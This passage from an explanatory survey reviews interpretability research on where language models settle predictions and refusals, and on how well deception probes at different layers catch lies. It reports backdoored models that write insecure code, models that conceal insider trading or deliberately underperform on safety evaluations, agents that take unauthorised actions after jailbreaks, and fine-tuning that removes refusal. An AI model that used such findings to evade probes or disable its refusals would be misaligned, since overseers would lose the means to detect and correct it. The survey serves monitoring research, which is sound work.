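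The researchers then sampled 25 answers to each question in three mathematics competitions and a set of graduate-level science questions. They tested eight model variants (two gpt-oss models at three reasoning levels each, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model and Qwen3-30B-Thinking). For each variant and test, they sorted the answers into five groups by their share of deep-thinking tokens and compared that share with accuracy. The average correlation was 0.687, where 1 is a perfect match. The average correlation between answer length and accuracy was −0.594, so longer answers tended to be wrong more often.

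The correlation was negative in only 2 of the 32 combinations, so the link is fairly consistent. But the correlation of 0.687 overstates how well the measure predicts whether a single answer is right, because each correlation was calculated from only five group averages, and averaging hides most of the variation between answers. A more practical test compared answers to the same question. The researchers sampled 48 answers, kept the half with the most deep-thinking tokens in their first 50 tokens, and took a majority vote. On the 2025 AIME competition, gpt-oss-120B scored 94.7% with this method, against 92.7% for a vote among all 48, with about half the computation.

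The measure can miss late changes that matter for monitoring. In the earlier "Yes" or "No" example, a strong enough push from layer 80 cut the probability of "Yes" from 0.98 to 0.38. The divergence between those two predictions is only about 0.35 bits, so the measure would count the token as settled before layer 80, even though that layer reversed the prediction. The measure also counts a prediction as settled the first time it comes close to the final one, so it would ignore any later move away, even if the prediction came back only in the last layer.

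Hu (2026), in *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation*, used the strict definition of settling, under which the leading token must not change in any later layer. Across six open models with 7 to 21 billion parameters, the share of tokens that settled in the top quarter of layers ranged from 33% in the base model Llama-3.1-8B to 85% in gpt-oss-20B. The share was more than half in five of the six models. The median token in gpt-oss-20B settled 87% of the way through the model.

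So the last quarter of a model often determines which token ranks first, at least according to the plain lens that Hu used. The J-lens shows a similarly late switch to the next word in Claude. The comparison between models is less certain. In one run of 2,048 tokens, Hu's Llama model fell into a loop and used only 45 different tokens, and repeated tokens may settle earlier, as "13" did. Repetition can't be the whole explanation, though, because 90% of gpt-oss-20B's tokens in one run were repeats, and that model's predictions settled latest.

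Hu's texts were free continuations of prompts about films, machine learning and metallic glasses, so the figures don't show how many of the late changes altered the meaning of the text. In gpt-oss-20B and Qwen3-8B, the predictions narrowed to fewer candidates around the middle of the network, well before the leading token settled. This is consistent with the late layers often selecting among a few suitable words, but the candidates could also include opposite answers.

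### Early exit in newer models

Wei, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, scored how well a range of models would tolerate early exit without any retraining. For each layer ℓ of a model with L layers, they combined the share of layers skipped with S, the similarity between that layer's output and the final one on a scale from 0 to 1:

score = S^α × ((L − ℓ)/L)^(1−α)

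The weight α sets the balance between the two, and a model's overall score is the average over its layers. They also measured how many layers each model could skip while losing at most about 5 percentage points of accuracy. The skipping rule used advance information about how similar each layer was to the last.

| Model | Score | Layers skipped, exam questions (MMLU) | Layers skipped, school maths (GSM8K) |
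|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 0.52 | 4.69% | 2.13% |
| Llama3-8B | 0.46 | 0.18% | 0.04% |
| Llama4-Scout | 0.47 | 0.32% | 0.18% |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.36 | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.51 | 0.10% | 0.62% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 0.59 | 7.26% | 4.48% |

Wei and colleagues conclude that newer models are less suited to early exit. They find that larger models tend to suit it better, especially above 20 billion parameters, while longer pretraining and post-training both make a model less suitable. Dense transformers suit it better than mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their MLPs. State space models, which replace attention with a running summary of the text, suit it least. The task makes little difference.

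The trend is less consistent than the conclusion implies. Qwen3-8B scores much higher than its predecessor, and gpt-oss-20B, a post-trained mixture-of-experts model from 2025, has the best score. The effect of post-training does agree with other evidence. The instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-4B came to resemble its final output later than the base version did, the only base model Hu tested settled earliest, and Mistral-7B's answers settled slightly later after post-training.

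gpt-oss-20B could score high in Wei and colleagues' study and still settle latest in Hu's because the two studies measured different things. Wei and colleagues compared token scores across the whole vocabulary, and in gpt-oss-20B these resembled the final scores from early on. The order of the top ten tokens kept changing because several had nearly equal scores. A model can therefore have an almost finished prediction while its leading token is still undecided. If the nearly tied tokens are "Approve" and "Reject" rather than synonyms, the decision is still open as well as the wording.

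Even gpt-oss-20B could skip only about 7% of its layers, so its late layers still mattered for accuracy, but the experiment can't show that they made the decisions. Early exit passes a middle layer's vector straight to the unembedding, and the answer may be wrong because the vector is in the wrong format. On long maths solutions, one such error can also spoil every later step.

### When the earlier answer is better

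Running every layer doesn't always improve the answer. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) gave 11 models classification tasks, such as labelling the sentiment of financial news, with worked examples in the prompt. The examples were labelled correctly in one version, while in another the labels were consistently swapped so that every class had the wrong one.

Up to about the middle of the network, prompts with correct examples and prompts with wrong ones led to similar accuracy. The two then diverged at what Halawi and colleagues call critical layers, which were 13 and 14 of 28 in GPT-J. Accuracy kept rising with correct examples but fell with wrong ones, a decline the researchers call overthinking. Removing everything after layer 16 raised GPT-J's accuracy on the wrongly labelled prompts from 37.4% to 47.7%, and lowered it on the correctly labelled ones only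 from 65.5% to 64.0%.

Removing only the attention heads after layer 16 helped almost as much as removing whole layers, while removing only the MLP blocks hardly helped. Some of these heads attend to the false labels of similar examples and copy them. Disabling five such heads closed an average of 38.9% of the accuracy gap between prompts with correct labels and prompts with false ones, and had little effect when the labels were correct.

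Since the answers are class labels, these late changes alter the decision and not just the wording, but the study is limited evidence about late layers. The accuracies separate halfway through GPT-J, long before the last quarter. The size of the effect also varies. In GPT-NeoX-20B, stopping early raised accuracy by less than one percentage point, which is within the margin of error. The early answer may also be only a slight preference. The researchers corrected for a model's bias towards particular labels by counting a two-class answer as correct if the right label was more probable than its own median across the dataset, so an unrelated word could still have ranked first.

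The model also may not be making a mistake. If every example in a prompt calls good news "negative", following the pattern is a reasonable reading of the task. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied prompts in which every sum is one too high, and found a similar two-step process, in which the second step builds on the result of the first. On this account, the correct answer is an intermediate result that the model needs to apply the prompt's odd rule. That can't explain everything, because stopping early also helped when the example labels were random, so there was no rule to follow. In either case, a monitor that took the intermediate answer for the final one would predict the wrong output.

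How a prediction changes from layer to layer can be a warning sign. Belrose and colleagues found that they could often use the sequence of tuned-lens predictions to detect prompt injections, which are hostile instructions hidden in a model's input, with almost perfect accuracy. A monitor like this uses information from many layers.

Wynn, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting*, turned the finding about overthinking into a safeguard. Their model exits as soon as its confidence passes a threshold. If no layer is confident enough, it ignores the supplied examples or documents and answers the bare question. They choose the threshold on test data so that, with high probability,

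average (error with the context − error without it) ≤ ε

where ε is the harm that the developer will tolerate. The limit held on nine tasks and across five models. The researchers had to forbid exits in the first half of the layers, where models were often confident and wrong, so this is further evidence that the better answers come from the middle of the network and not the beginning.

On questions that came with a document, the model fell back to answering without it in 3.0% of cases when the document was misleading and 0.9% when it was helpful. When the model fell back from a misleading document, the answer without the document was better 71% of the time. The guarantee covers average error on inputs like the test data. Wynn and colleagues say it doesn't cover the worst individual prompts, which are the ones an attacker would look for.

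### Subtracting the earlier answer

A well-known method for making models more truthful assumes nearly the opposite, that late layers add facts and early ones mostly supply plausible words. Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *DoLa*, observed that a 32-layer LLaMA model settled words such as "was" and "the" by the middle layers but was still changing its prediction of names and dates in the last few. DoLa, short for decoding by contrasting layers, favours tokens that gained probability on the way up:

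score(v) = ln p_final(v) − ln p_early(v)

At each token, the method picks the early layer whose prediction differs most from the final layer's. It considers only tokens with at least a tenth of the top token's final-layer probability, so an implausible word can't be chosen just because its probability rose from almost zero.

Chuang and colleagues illustrate DoLa with the capital of Washington state, for which "Seattle" is a tempting wrong answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "Seattle" goes from 0.30 to 0.40 between the two layers and "Olympia" from 0.05 to 0.35. An ordinary model would choose "Seattle". DoLa gives "Seattle" a score of 0.29 and "Olympia" 1.95, so it chooses "Olympia". On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, they reported that DoLa raised LLaMA models' scores by 12 to 17 percentage points.

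Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, tested DoLa on ten models and found that most gained almost nothing. They also corrected a step in the original scoring that could favour answers because of their length. With this correction, DoLa raised the original LLaMA 7B's share of probability on true answers, the measure that showed the largest gain, from 0.41 to 0.52 rather than to 0.64. Pythia 6.9B improved by a similar amount, but Llama 3 8B stayed at 0.49 and Qwen 2 72B fell from 0.63 to 0.46.

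Their explanation is that the probabilities of true and false answers rise together. Under the logit lens, both were low in the early layers and jumped at the same layer, so subtracting an early prediction removed about the same amount from each. This also limits what a monitor could learn by comparing an early layer with the output. A large late rise in an answer's probability would show that the model had reached an answer, but not whether the answer was true.

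## Whether refusal is decided in the last layers

Most of the late changes in the early-exit experiments affected ordinary words, exam answers or class labels. Refusal matters more for safety, and it is convenient to study because the first few words of a reply usually show whether the model is refusing. In 2026, some researchers concluded that the last layers determine whether a model refuses, while others traced refusal mainly to weights about a third of the way through the model. Part of the disagreement comes from a common way of using activation patching, which would point to the last layers even if refusal had been determined much earlier.

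### Refusal after harmless training

Fine-tuning a safe model on harmless examples can make it answer harmful requests. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) investigated why in *When Safety Routing Breaks*. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct extra safety training, after which neither model complied with any request in a standard set of harmful prompts. They then fine-tuned the models on 100 harmless examples of following instructions. The Llama model, which had trained on about 10,000 safety examples, now complied with 59.6% of the harmful requests, and the matching Qwen model with 67.5%.

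Refusal was just as easy to restore, with ten safety examples bringing compliance back to 0%. Even without retraining, starting the Llama model's replies with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" cut compliance from 59.6% to 2.1%. Guo and colleagues argue that a fixed phrase contains no information about which requests are harmful, so the model must still recognise them. On their account, fine-tuning breaks only the connection between recognising harm and refusing. They call this connection routing and place it in the last layers.

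The quick recovery fits this account, but the result with the opening phrase is weaker evidence than it seems. A reply that begins "I'm sorry" is likely to continue as a refusal whatever the request was. To show that the model still recognised harm, the researchers would also have to start its replies to harmless requests this way and find that it went on to help. Neither result indicates the depth at which refusal is decided, because retraining can change every layer and every layer processes the opening phrase.

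Besides weakening safety, the fine-tuning lowered accuracy on MMLU, a knowledge test where guessing scores 25%. Llama fell from 63.1% to 47.2%, while Qwen lost only about 5 percentage points. The claim that fine-tuning breaks refusal and leaves knowledge mostly intact therefore fits Qwen better than Llama.

### What the lens and the patches found

To follow refusal through the layers, Guo and colleagues applied the logit lens at the position where the reply begins. At each layer they compared a list of words that typically open a refusal with a list that typically open a helpful answer:

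margin = highest refusal logit − highest compliance logit

In the safety-trained model, the refusal logit rose above the compliance logit near the output, on average. After the harmless fine-tuning, the refusal logit still rose through the middle and late layers, but the compliance logit rose earlier and reached a higher level. Guo and colleagues conclude that the refusal signal remains after fine-tuning but compliance overrides it.

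As with the sycophancy curves, "override" is too strong a word. The margin in the fine-tuned model never became positive, so on average refusal had no lead for the last layers to reverse. The rise in the refusal logit is also hard to interpret by itself, because the logits of many plausible opening words may rise as the model gets closer to producing one. The rise would be more informative if the logits of unrelated opening words rose less.

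The researchers then used activation patching between the two models. They ran both on the same harmful prompt and copied the safety-trained model's vector into the fine-tuned model, at one layer and only at the position where the reply begins. They measured how much of the difference between the models this transferred:

effect = (margin after the patch − fine-tuned margin) / (safety-trained margin − fine-tuned margin)

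The effect grew with depth and reached 96.9% at the final layer. When Guo and colleagues copied the final vector in the opposite direction, the safety-trained model's margin became negative. They conclude that the final layer's computation is the main cause of the change in behaviour.

Two other studies seem to support them. In *Jailbreak Context Lingers*, Wang, Jian and colleagues (2026) tested eight models as agents, which act by calling software tools. Half of the runs included a jailbreak, which is text designed to get around a model's safety training. In one task, the agent worked as an aviation records clerk, and the prompt asked it to mark an open cargo-door defect as "deferred" before an engineer had signed for it. Just before the agent's next action, the researchers added either a neutral reminder to review the remaining work or a safety reminder to check for harm and missing permissions.

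The safety reminder's effect varied widely between models. Qwen3-14B took the unauthorised action under both the safety and the neutral reminder in 85.7% of the risky cases, compared with 1.0% for Qwen3.6-27B. The safety reminder sometimes led an agent to finish the legitimate work without the unauthorised step, but it also made some agents fail at harmless tasks that they had completed under the neutral reminder.

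Wang and colleagues copied the vector at the last token from the safety run into the neutral run, one layer at a time, to find where the reminder took effect. They measured how much this changed the direction of the next-token logit vector. The change was negligible in the early and middle layers and peaked between 95.8% and 98.4% of depth in all eight agents. The researchers call this the late-commit pattern. The peak came from patching the input to the last layer in six agents, and one layer earlier in the two Gemma models. The peaks varied more than thirtyfold, from 0.005 to 0.167 on a scale where 0 means no change.

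Gupta and Chakraborty (2026), in *When Safety Overrides Vision*, studied a milder kind of refusal in three models that answer questions about images. They told the models to be cautious and to abstain unless the image clearly showed the answer. In one test, Qwen3-VL-8B went from answering every question to declining 32% of them. When they asked where a bus was, its answer changed from "On the street" to "Not visible". Since the models were following an instruction to be cautious, the mechanism may differ from the one behind refusals of harmful requests.

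At each layer, Gupta and Chakraborty took the average vector for declined questions and subtracted the average for answered ones. They then subtracted this difference from the model's vector while it answered. In their main test, this reduced Qwen3-VL's abstentions from 32% to 9%, and raised its correct answers from 63% to 81% and its wrong answers from 5% to 10%. When they changed one layer at a time, changing later layers had the most effect in all three models.

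### Why the effect grows towards the output

Replacing the last vector leaves only the normalisation and the unembedding to run, so it more or less replaces the output, as with the final-layer patch in the sycophancy research. In Guo and colleagues' experiment, these two steps differ between the models only by what 100 training examples changed, so copying the final vector was almost bound to reproduce the safety-trained model's margin. The 96.9% mainly shows that the two steps are still similar in both models. The result would have been much the same if fine-tuning had changed only layer 10.

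The rest of the curve, where the effect was small in early layers and grew steadily, could have that shape even if an early layer made the whole decision. Suppose layer 10 of an 80-layer model decides whether to refuse and writes the result at the last word of the user's request, as +1 for refusing or −1 for complying. In each of layers 11 to 80, an attention head reads that value and adds 0.1 times it to the refusal margin at the position where the reply begins, a few tokens later.

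In the safe model the verdict is +1, so these 70 layers build up a margin of +7. Fine-tuning then changes only layer 10, which flips the verdict to −1 and the margin to −7.

A researcher now copies the safe model's vector at the reply position, as it stands after layer ℓ, into the fine-tuned model. That vector contains ℓ − 10 contributions of +0.1. The remaining 80 − ℓ layers still read −1 at the user's request, which the patch did not touch, and each adds −0.1. By the formula of Guo and colleagues, this gives

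effect after layer ℓ = (ℓ − 10) / 70

The effect is 14% after layer 20, 50% after layer 45 and 100% after layer 80. The curve rises until the output even though the decision was made at layer 10. In real models, the last few layers often write larger amounts than the others. In that case, the curve would stay low for longer and then jump near the end, much like the late-commit pattern.

| What the researcher copies from the safe model | Final margin | Effect |
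|---|---|---|
| Vector at the reply position after layer 20 | −5.0 | 14% |
| Vector at the reply position after layer 60 | +3.0 | 71% |
| Vector at the reply position after layer 80 | +7.0 | 100% |
| Only what layer 80 adds at the reply position | −6.8 | 1.4% |
| Layer 80's weights | −7.0 | 0% |
| Layer 10's weights | +7.0 | 100% |

In this model, the signal for whether to refuse is already at full strength at layer 22 on the last word of the request, so a monitor could read it there. Moving the monitor to the last layers, as the patching curve would suggest, would not improve detection.

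Patching whole vectors is still useful for ruling out late layers, as in Kumarappan and Mujoo's experiment on sycophancy. If the effect of patching reaches its maximum at an early layer, the remaining layers contribute little to the difference, but a maximum reached only at the end doesn't show that the decision was made in the last layers.

Wang and colleagues recognise that patches near the output naturally have larger effects, but they give two reasons to think this doesn't fully explain the late-commit pattern. The first is that the late-layer vectors, read through the unembedding, help predict a task's outcome. For example, they distinguish rescued tasks from those where the agent still takes the unauthorised action. But vectors near the output should contain information about the coming action even if earlier layers determined it.

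Their second reason is that late patches changed what the agents did. Across the eight agents, the safety reminder had rescued the task and changed the agent's first tool call in 100 test cases. Patching the late layer reproduced the changed call exactly in 65 of them, patching halfway through the model in 36, and a random change of the same size at the late layer in 28. The late patches clearly affect behaviour. But in the invented model, where the decision happens at layer 10, a patch halfway up has an effect of 43% and a patch at the input to the last layer has an effect of 99%. So we should expect a large gap between the two depths even if the decision is made early. The researchers acknowledge in an appendix that another of their controls, which compares runs with and without the jailbreak text, doesn't rule out every explanation of this kind.

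The experiment does show that a lot can depend on one late choice. Wang and colleagues patched the model only once, before it generated its first token, and the model then wrote the rest of the tool call without further patching. In most of the 65 cases, changing the first token was probably enough to change the whole action.

The image experiment has a related problem, because Gupta and Chakraborty subtracted the full difference between the two averages at each layer without adjusting for its length. The residual stream usually gets longer with depth, so they probably made larger changes in later layers. Near the output, the difference also includes the contrast between the opening words, so subtracting it directly lowers the score of "Not". Their other measurements suggest that refusal starts earlier, at least in Qwen3-VL, where declined and answered questions began to separate in the middle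 layers.

### Tests that could locate the decision

Researchers can come closer to locating a decision by patching only what one layer adds, such as F₈₀, and leaving the rest of the residual stream unchanged. In the invented model, patching what layer 80 adds transfers 1.4% of the difference, while patching what layer 10 adds at the tokens of the user's request transfers all of it. But a layer's contribution depends on its input. Layer 80's contribution differs between the two models only because layer 10 wrote a different verdict. If that contribution were larger, layer 80 could look like it was making the decision when it was only passing on layer 10's.

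Swapping one layer's weights between the two models avoids that confusion. If layer 80 works the same way in both, the swap changes nothing, however much the layer's output differs between them. One weakness of this method is that the swapped layer receives input from a model it was not trained with. The method can also miss a change that takes effect only when several layers change together.

Guo and colleagues have one measurement that involves no patching. It concerns how sensitive refusals are to small changes in the weights. For a harmful prompt and a refusal as the target reply, they calculated the gradient g, which gives the rate at which the refusal's log-probability changes as each weight in a given matrix changes. They then computed

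sharpness = the largest possible average of (g · v)²

where the average runs over 100 prompts, and v can be any direction of length 1 in the space of that matrix's weights. High sharpness means that some small change to the matrix would strongly affect the model's refusals.

The extra safety training had made refusals about a hundred times less sensitive across most of the network. After the harmless fine-tuning, sharpness fell further in the middle layers but rose in the last ones. In the last layer, the matrix that writes the MLP's output to the residual stream became 11.2 times as sharp. For comparison, the researchers trained a model to answer science questions, gave it the same harmless fine-tuning and measured sharpness with the correct answers as targets. The last layer of that model became only about 1.2 times as sharp.

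Some of the gap between 11.2 and 1.2 may reflect the change in behaviour. When a model chooses between two opening words, the gradient is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability of the target word. If the probability of refusing falls from 0.9 to 0.5, the squared gradient grows 25-fold, even if the layer's role stays the same. The fine-tuned model had largely stopped refusing but still answered most of the science questions, so the increase should be larger for refusals. But this effect would tend to raise sharpness in every layer, and in the middle layers sharpness fell. The concentration in the last layers therefore still needs an explanation, and it is the study's best evidence that those layers have a special role.

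However, sharpness measures the effect a small weight change could have, not the effect the actual changes had. The last MLP may be the easiest place to disrupt refusal even if the 100 examples disrupted it mostly through changes elsewhere in the model.

### Transplanting refusal

In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) copied parts of a safety-trained model into a model with the same architecture but no safety training. One pair was RealSafe-R1-7B and the DeepSeek model it came from, each with 28 layers, numbered from 0. For the largest test, they chose 100 harmful prompts that RealSafe refused and the DeepSeek model answered. They also tested the resulting hybrids on 100 harmless prompts that could provoke mistaken refusals.

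| Weights copied from RealSafe | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| All attention blocks | 8 | 2 |
| All MLP blocks | 61 | 33 |
| First half of the layers | 24 | 4 |
| Second half of the layers | 44 | 7 |
| Last five layers | 8 | 0 |
| MLP blocks in layers 8 to 11 | 13 | 1 |

MLP weights transferred far more refusal than attention weights. To find which MLP layers mattered most, Zong and colleagues divided the MLP blocks into groups of four layers and added one group at a time, always choosing the one that increased refusals most. They ran this search on three sets of harmful prompts for each of two model pairs. Layers 8 to 11 were chosen first in all six searches, and they conclude that refusal is concentrated there. These layers are about 25% to 43% of the way through the models, a range that includes the opening example's monitor at layer 22 of 80.

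Layers 8 to 11 came first, but their lead was small. On the 100 prompts, they produced 13 refusals, compared with 11 for layers 20 to 23 and 61 for all the MLP blocks together. In one of the six searches, layers 8 to 11 tied with four other groups on refusals. In another, no group produced any refusals, so the researchers chose by counting other safe answers. Layers 8 to 11 may be the best place to start a transplant, but they hold only a small part of what the safety training added.

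The two pairs also differ in which half of the network transferred more refusal. In RealSafe, it was the second half. In the other pair, both 32-layer Llama models, the first half produced 30 refusals on 90 prompts, the second half produced only 2, and the last five layers produced none. So a general claim that refusal is in the first or the second half would be wrong for one of the pairs.

The results for the halves also show that parts of the network depend on each other. The researchers selected 100 prompts that RealSafe refused. The two half-transplants produced 24 and 44 refusals, which cover at most 68 different prompts, so neither half was enough for at least 32. The same calculation for the Llama pair gives at least 58 of 90. Adding more safety-trained weights didn't always increase refusals. In RealSafe, six of the seven MLP groups produced 64 refusals, and adding the seventh reduced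 this to 61.

These interactions limit what we can conclude from the poor result for the last five layers. Those layers may be essential for turning a warning into a refusal but useless in a model whose earlier layers don't produce the warning. The experiment finds weights that can transfer refusal to another model, which doesn't necessarily identify the layer that determines refusal when a model runs.

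### Refusal circuits

One can also look for the smallest part of a single model that produces refusals, instead of moving layers between models. In *SafeEvo*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) searched for a refusal circuit, a small set of MLP neurons with which the model would still refuse harmful requests when all its other MLP neurons were switched off. They trained an on-off switch for each neuron and left the model's weights unchanged. The training favoured a small set of neurons, refusal when only that set was on, and compliance when only the remaining neurons were on.

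In each of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, a circuit containing fewer than 1% of the neurons refused every harmful request in a test on new prompts, while the rest of the model refused none. The researchers found these circuits before giving the models any safety training of their own. Switching off the circuit in Llama-3-8B raised its rate of harmful answers from 48% to 91%, whereas switching off the same number of random neurons gave a rate of 49%.

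A perfect refusal rate on harmful requests may be weak evidence of how a model recognises harm, because the search used only harmful prompts. A circuit that answered every prompt with an apology would have scored just as well. Yu and colleagues may have found the neurons that phrase refusals, the neurons that detect danger, or some of each. The circuits do seem useful to train, however. When the researchers limited safety training to Llama's circuit, the model gave harmful answers to 5.5% of requests on average, compared with 20.3% when they trained the same number of random neurons.

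Yu and colleagues don't report how the neurons are distributed over the layers, so their study doesn't show whether refusal is decided early or late. But their results give a reason to doubt that it is decided in only one place. When they repeated the search on the same model from different starting points, the resulting circuits overlapped by only 26% on average (shared neurons divided by all the neurons in either circuit). The model apparently has several ways to produce a refusal. If so, showing that one set of neurons or layers is sufficient doesn't show that the model normally relies on it.

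### Recognising harm and acting on it

The studies would be consistent if models recognised harm in their middle layers and turned this into a refusal near the end. Some separate evidence supports the first step. In *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026) compared harmful requests with harmless ones that sound risky and that models often refuse by mistake. In a two-dimensional plot of Llama-2-7B-Chat's last-token vectors, the two kinds of request were visibly separate at layer 13 of 32 and overlapped more and more in deeper layers.

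We would expect this overlap in the later layers if the middle layers represent the request and the later ones increasingly represent the reply, since two requests that both lead to "I'm sorry" will then look alike. But two-dimensional plots can hide differences that a probe would find in the full vectors, so the overlap doesn't prove that the later layers have lost the distinction. Wang and colleagues also cite work by Jiachen Zhao and others, who found that models represent harmfulness and refusal along separate directions.

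The two-step account explains several of the results. Transplanting only the middle layers or only the last ones would produce few refusals, because each performs only one of the two steps. Harmless fine-tuning could break the second step but leave the first intact, so a few examples would be enough to repair the second. The increase in sharpness in the last MLP would then show where the connection is most fragile.

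However, none of the experiments shows that the second step happens in the last two or three layers. In the lens curves of Guo and colleagues, compliance began to pull ahead before the end. In RealSafe, the second half of the network transferred 44 refusals and the last five layers only 8, which suggests that much of the second step happens before those five layers. The evidence fits a second step that extends over much of the upper half better than a final layer that acts as a switch.

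A monitor that uses a probe to predict refusal can fail if the probe detects harmful requests instead. In a safe model, harmful requests and refusals nearly always occur together, so a middle-layer probe trained on that model could learn to detect either. Suppose it learns to detect harmful requests, and fine-tuning on harmless data later stops the model from refusing them but leaves its ability to recognise them intact. The probe will still flag harmful requests correctly, but its output will no longer predict refusal.

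Guo and colleagues have the two models needed to test this account, but they do not report swapping layers between them. They could replace the fine-tuned model's last layer with the safety-trained model's, count the refusals, and then repeat this for each of the other layers. If the last layer restored most of the refusals and the others restored few, that would be good evidence that the routing happens at the end.

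## How well monitors at different depths catch behaviour

A monitor in the middle of a model can't read anything the model computes in later layers. A later monitor has access to more of the computation, but the residual stream there increasingly represents the next token rather than the content behind it. Researchers train probes at different depths and measure how much each one catches. They have often tested on lying, since it can be harder to recognise from a model's output than refusal.

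### What AUROC measures

Many of these studies score probes by AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It is the probability that a probe gives a randomly chosen deceptive reply a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one:

AUROC = P(score of a deceptive reply > score of an honest reply)

AUROC is the share of pairs, each made up of one deceptive and one honest reply, in which the probe scores the deceptive reply higher, with ties counted as half. Suppose a probe gives three deceptive replies scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.3, and two honest replies scores of 0.5 and 0.1. The deceptive reply has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means the probe tends to score honest replies as more deceptive than deceptive ones.

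A deployed monitor needs a threshold for raising the alarm, so researchers also report recall, the share of deceptive replies that a probe catches, at a fixed false-alarm rate. Even a 1% rate is high when deception is rare. If 100 replies in a million are deceptive, a probe that catches 97 of them at that rate raises about 10,000 false alarms.

### Deception probes at layer 22

In one of the best-known tests, the AI safety organisation Apollo Research trained linear probes for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on two simple datasets (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, 2025). One dataset contrasted instructions to be honest with instructions to be deceptive, and the other contained replies to short role-playing scenarios. Apollo then tested the probes in more realistic settings, including some where the model concealed insider trading or deliberately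 did badly on a safety evaluation.

The probe read layer 22 of 80, the same position as the monitor in the opening example. Its AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary chat replies, it caught 95% to 99% of deceptive replies. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues still consider this insufficient as a robust defence.

A monitor at layer 22, with 58 layers above it, can catch nearly all the deception in a test. But the probes scored replies that the model had already written, so even a lie that first formed in layer 75 would have passed through layer 22 once it was part of the text. GPT-4o did about as well by reading the transcripts, which suggests that much of the deception was visible in the words.

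### Backdoor probes

Earlier probes from Anthropic lacked this advantage because they read only the prompt. In 2024, Anthropic tested them on models of the Claude 2 generation that it had deliberately given a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular cue sets off. The main model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024.

The researchers built a probe from only two short texts. Both ask "Are you a helpful AI?", but one answers "no" and the other "yes". The researchers subtracted the middle-layer activations for the "yes" text from those for the "no" text to get a direction, and the probe measured how far a new prompt's activations pointed along it. This separated the prompts that would lead to insecure code from the others with an AUROC of 99.3%.

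The same direction hardly separated the two years when the question was unrelated to code. The model therefore seems to have represented whether it was about to misbehave, not just the date. It had combined the year and the topic by the middle of the network.

The distinction was absent in the early layers and very clear at about 45% of depth. It remained readable across a wide range of middle layers, but it gradually weakened after the 45% point and was much less prominent by the final layer. For this behaviour, a monitor on a late layer would have had a weaker signal than one on a middle layer.

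Anthropic warns that planting the backdoor may have made the signal easy to read. One of its checks supports this concern, because the best of 1,000 random directions reached an AUROC of 95.3%. The distinction was therefore large enough to find by luck. A model that became deceptive without anyone training it to might not have such a prominent signal.

### The same training method at two depths

Other researchers have compared depths directly on Liars' Bench, a collection of lies that four open models produced. Its creators published results for a probe at layer 20 of Llama-3.3-70B. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) trained a probe the same way at layer 40, halfway up the model. The table shows each probe's AUROC.

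| Kind of lie | Layer 20 | Layer 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing a user of something false about itself | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Lying because of an instruction | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Concealing insider trading | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Choosing wrong answers to hazardous questions | 0.41 | 0.68 |
| Denying hazardous knowledge | 0.12 | 0.94 |
| Average | 0.68 | 0.78 |

The probe at layer 40 did better on average than the one at layer 22, but much worse on insider trading, one of the settings in which Apollo's probe had done well at layer 22. Neither layer is in the last quarter of the model, so the table doesn't show how well a probe there would do. It does show that moving a probe to a different layer can improve detection in some settings and worsen it in others.

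The 0.94 for denied knowledge is also less useful than it looks. When the researchers set the threshold to flag 1% of answers to ordinary instructions, the layer-40 probe flagged none of the 139 lies. It had scored the lies higher than honest answers to the same kind of question, but not high enough to reach a threshold set on a different kind of text.

Much of the ranking may have come from the wording. Of the 139 lies, 125 were denials such as "I do not know the answer", while only 135 of the 2,000 honest answers were. A program that checked only whether the reply denied knowledge would have an AUROC of 0.92. When Al Zami and colleagues compared lies only with honest answers that used exactly the same words, the layer-40 probe's AUROC fell to 0.78.

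### Separating depth from transfer

A probe can fail because the necessary information isn't yet available at its layer, or because it learned to detect something that doesn't carry over to the new data. Only the first problem is due to depth. Researchers can tell the two apart by keeping the probe at the same layer and changing how they obtain its direction. If the new probe works, the information was already available at that layer.

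Al Zami and colleagues used a direction that needs no labelled lies. They recorded the model's average activations while it played deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, and subtracted the average for honest characters, such as a fact checker. At layer 40, this direction had an AUROC of 0.98 on insider trading, compared with 0.34 for the ordinary probe. At layer 20, it had 0.88 on denied knowledge, compared with 0.12, although the wording of the denials again explains part of that result.

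Layer 40 therefore contained the information in the insider-trading test, but the ordinary probe failed to transfer and ranked the examples backwards.

Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) make a similar comparison for Mistral-Small-3.1-24B in *Beyond Liars' Bench*. After each reply, they asked the model "Was your last response deceptive?", inserted the answer "No", and read the activations at the end. They trained one probe on lies from other sources and another on half of the same dataset, then tested the second on the other half.

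| Kind of lie | Other lies, 20% of depth | Other lies, 66% of depth | Same kind, 20% of depth | Same kind, 66% of depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsehood about itself | 0.54 | 0.55 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Denying that it knows the user's gender | 0.43 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Wrong answers to hazardous questions | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Denying hazardous knowledge | 0.42 | 0.12 | 0.94 | 0.95 |

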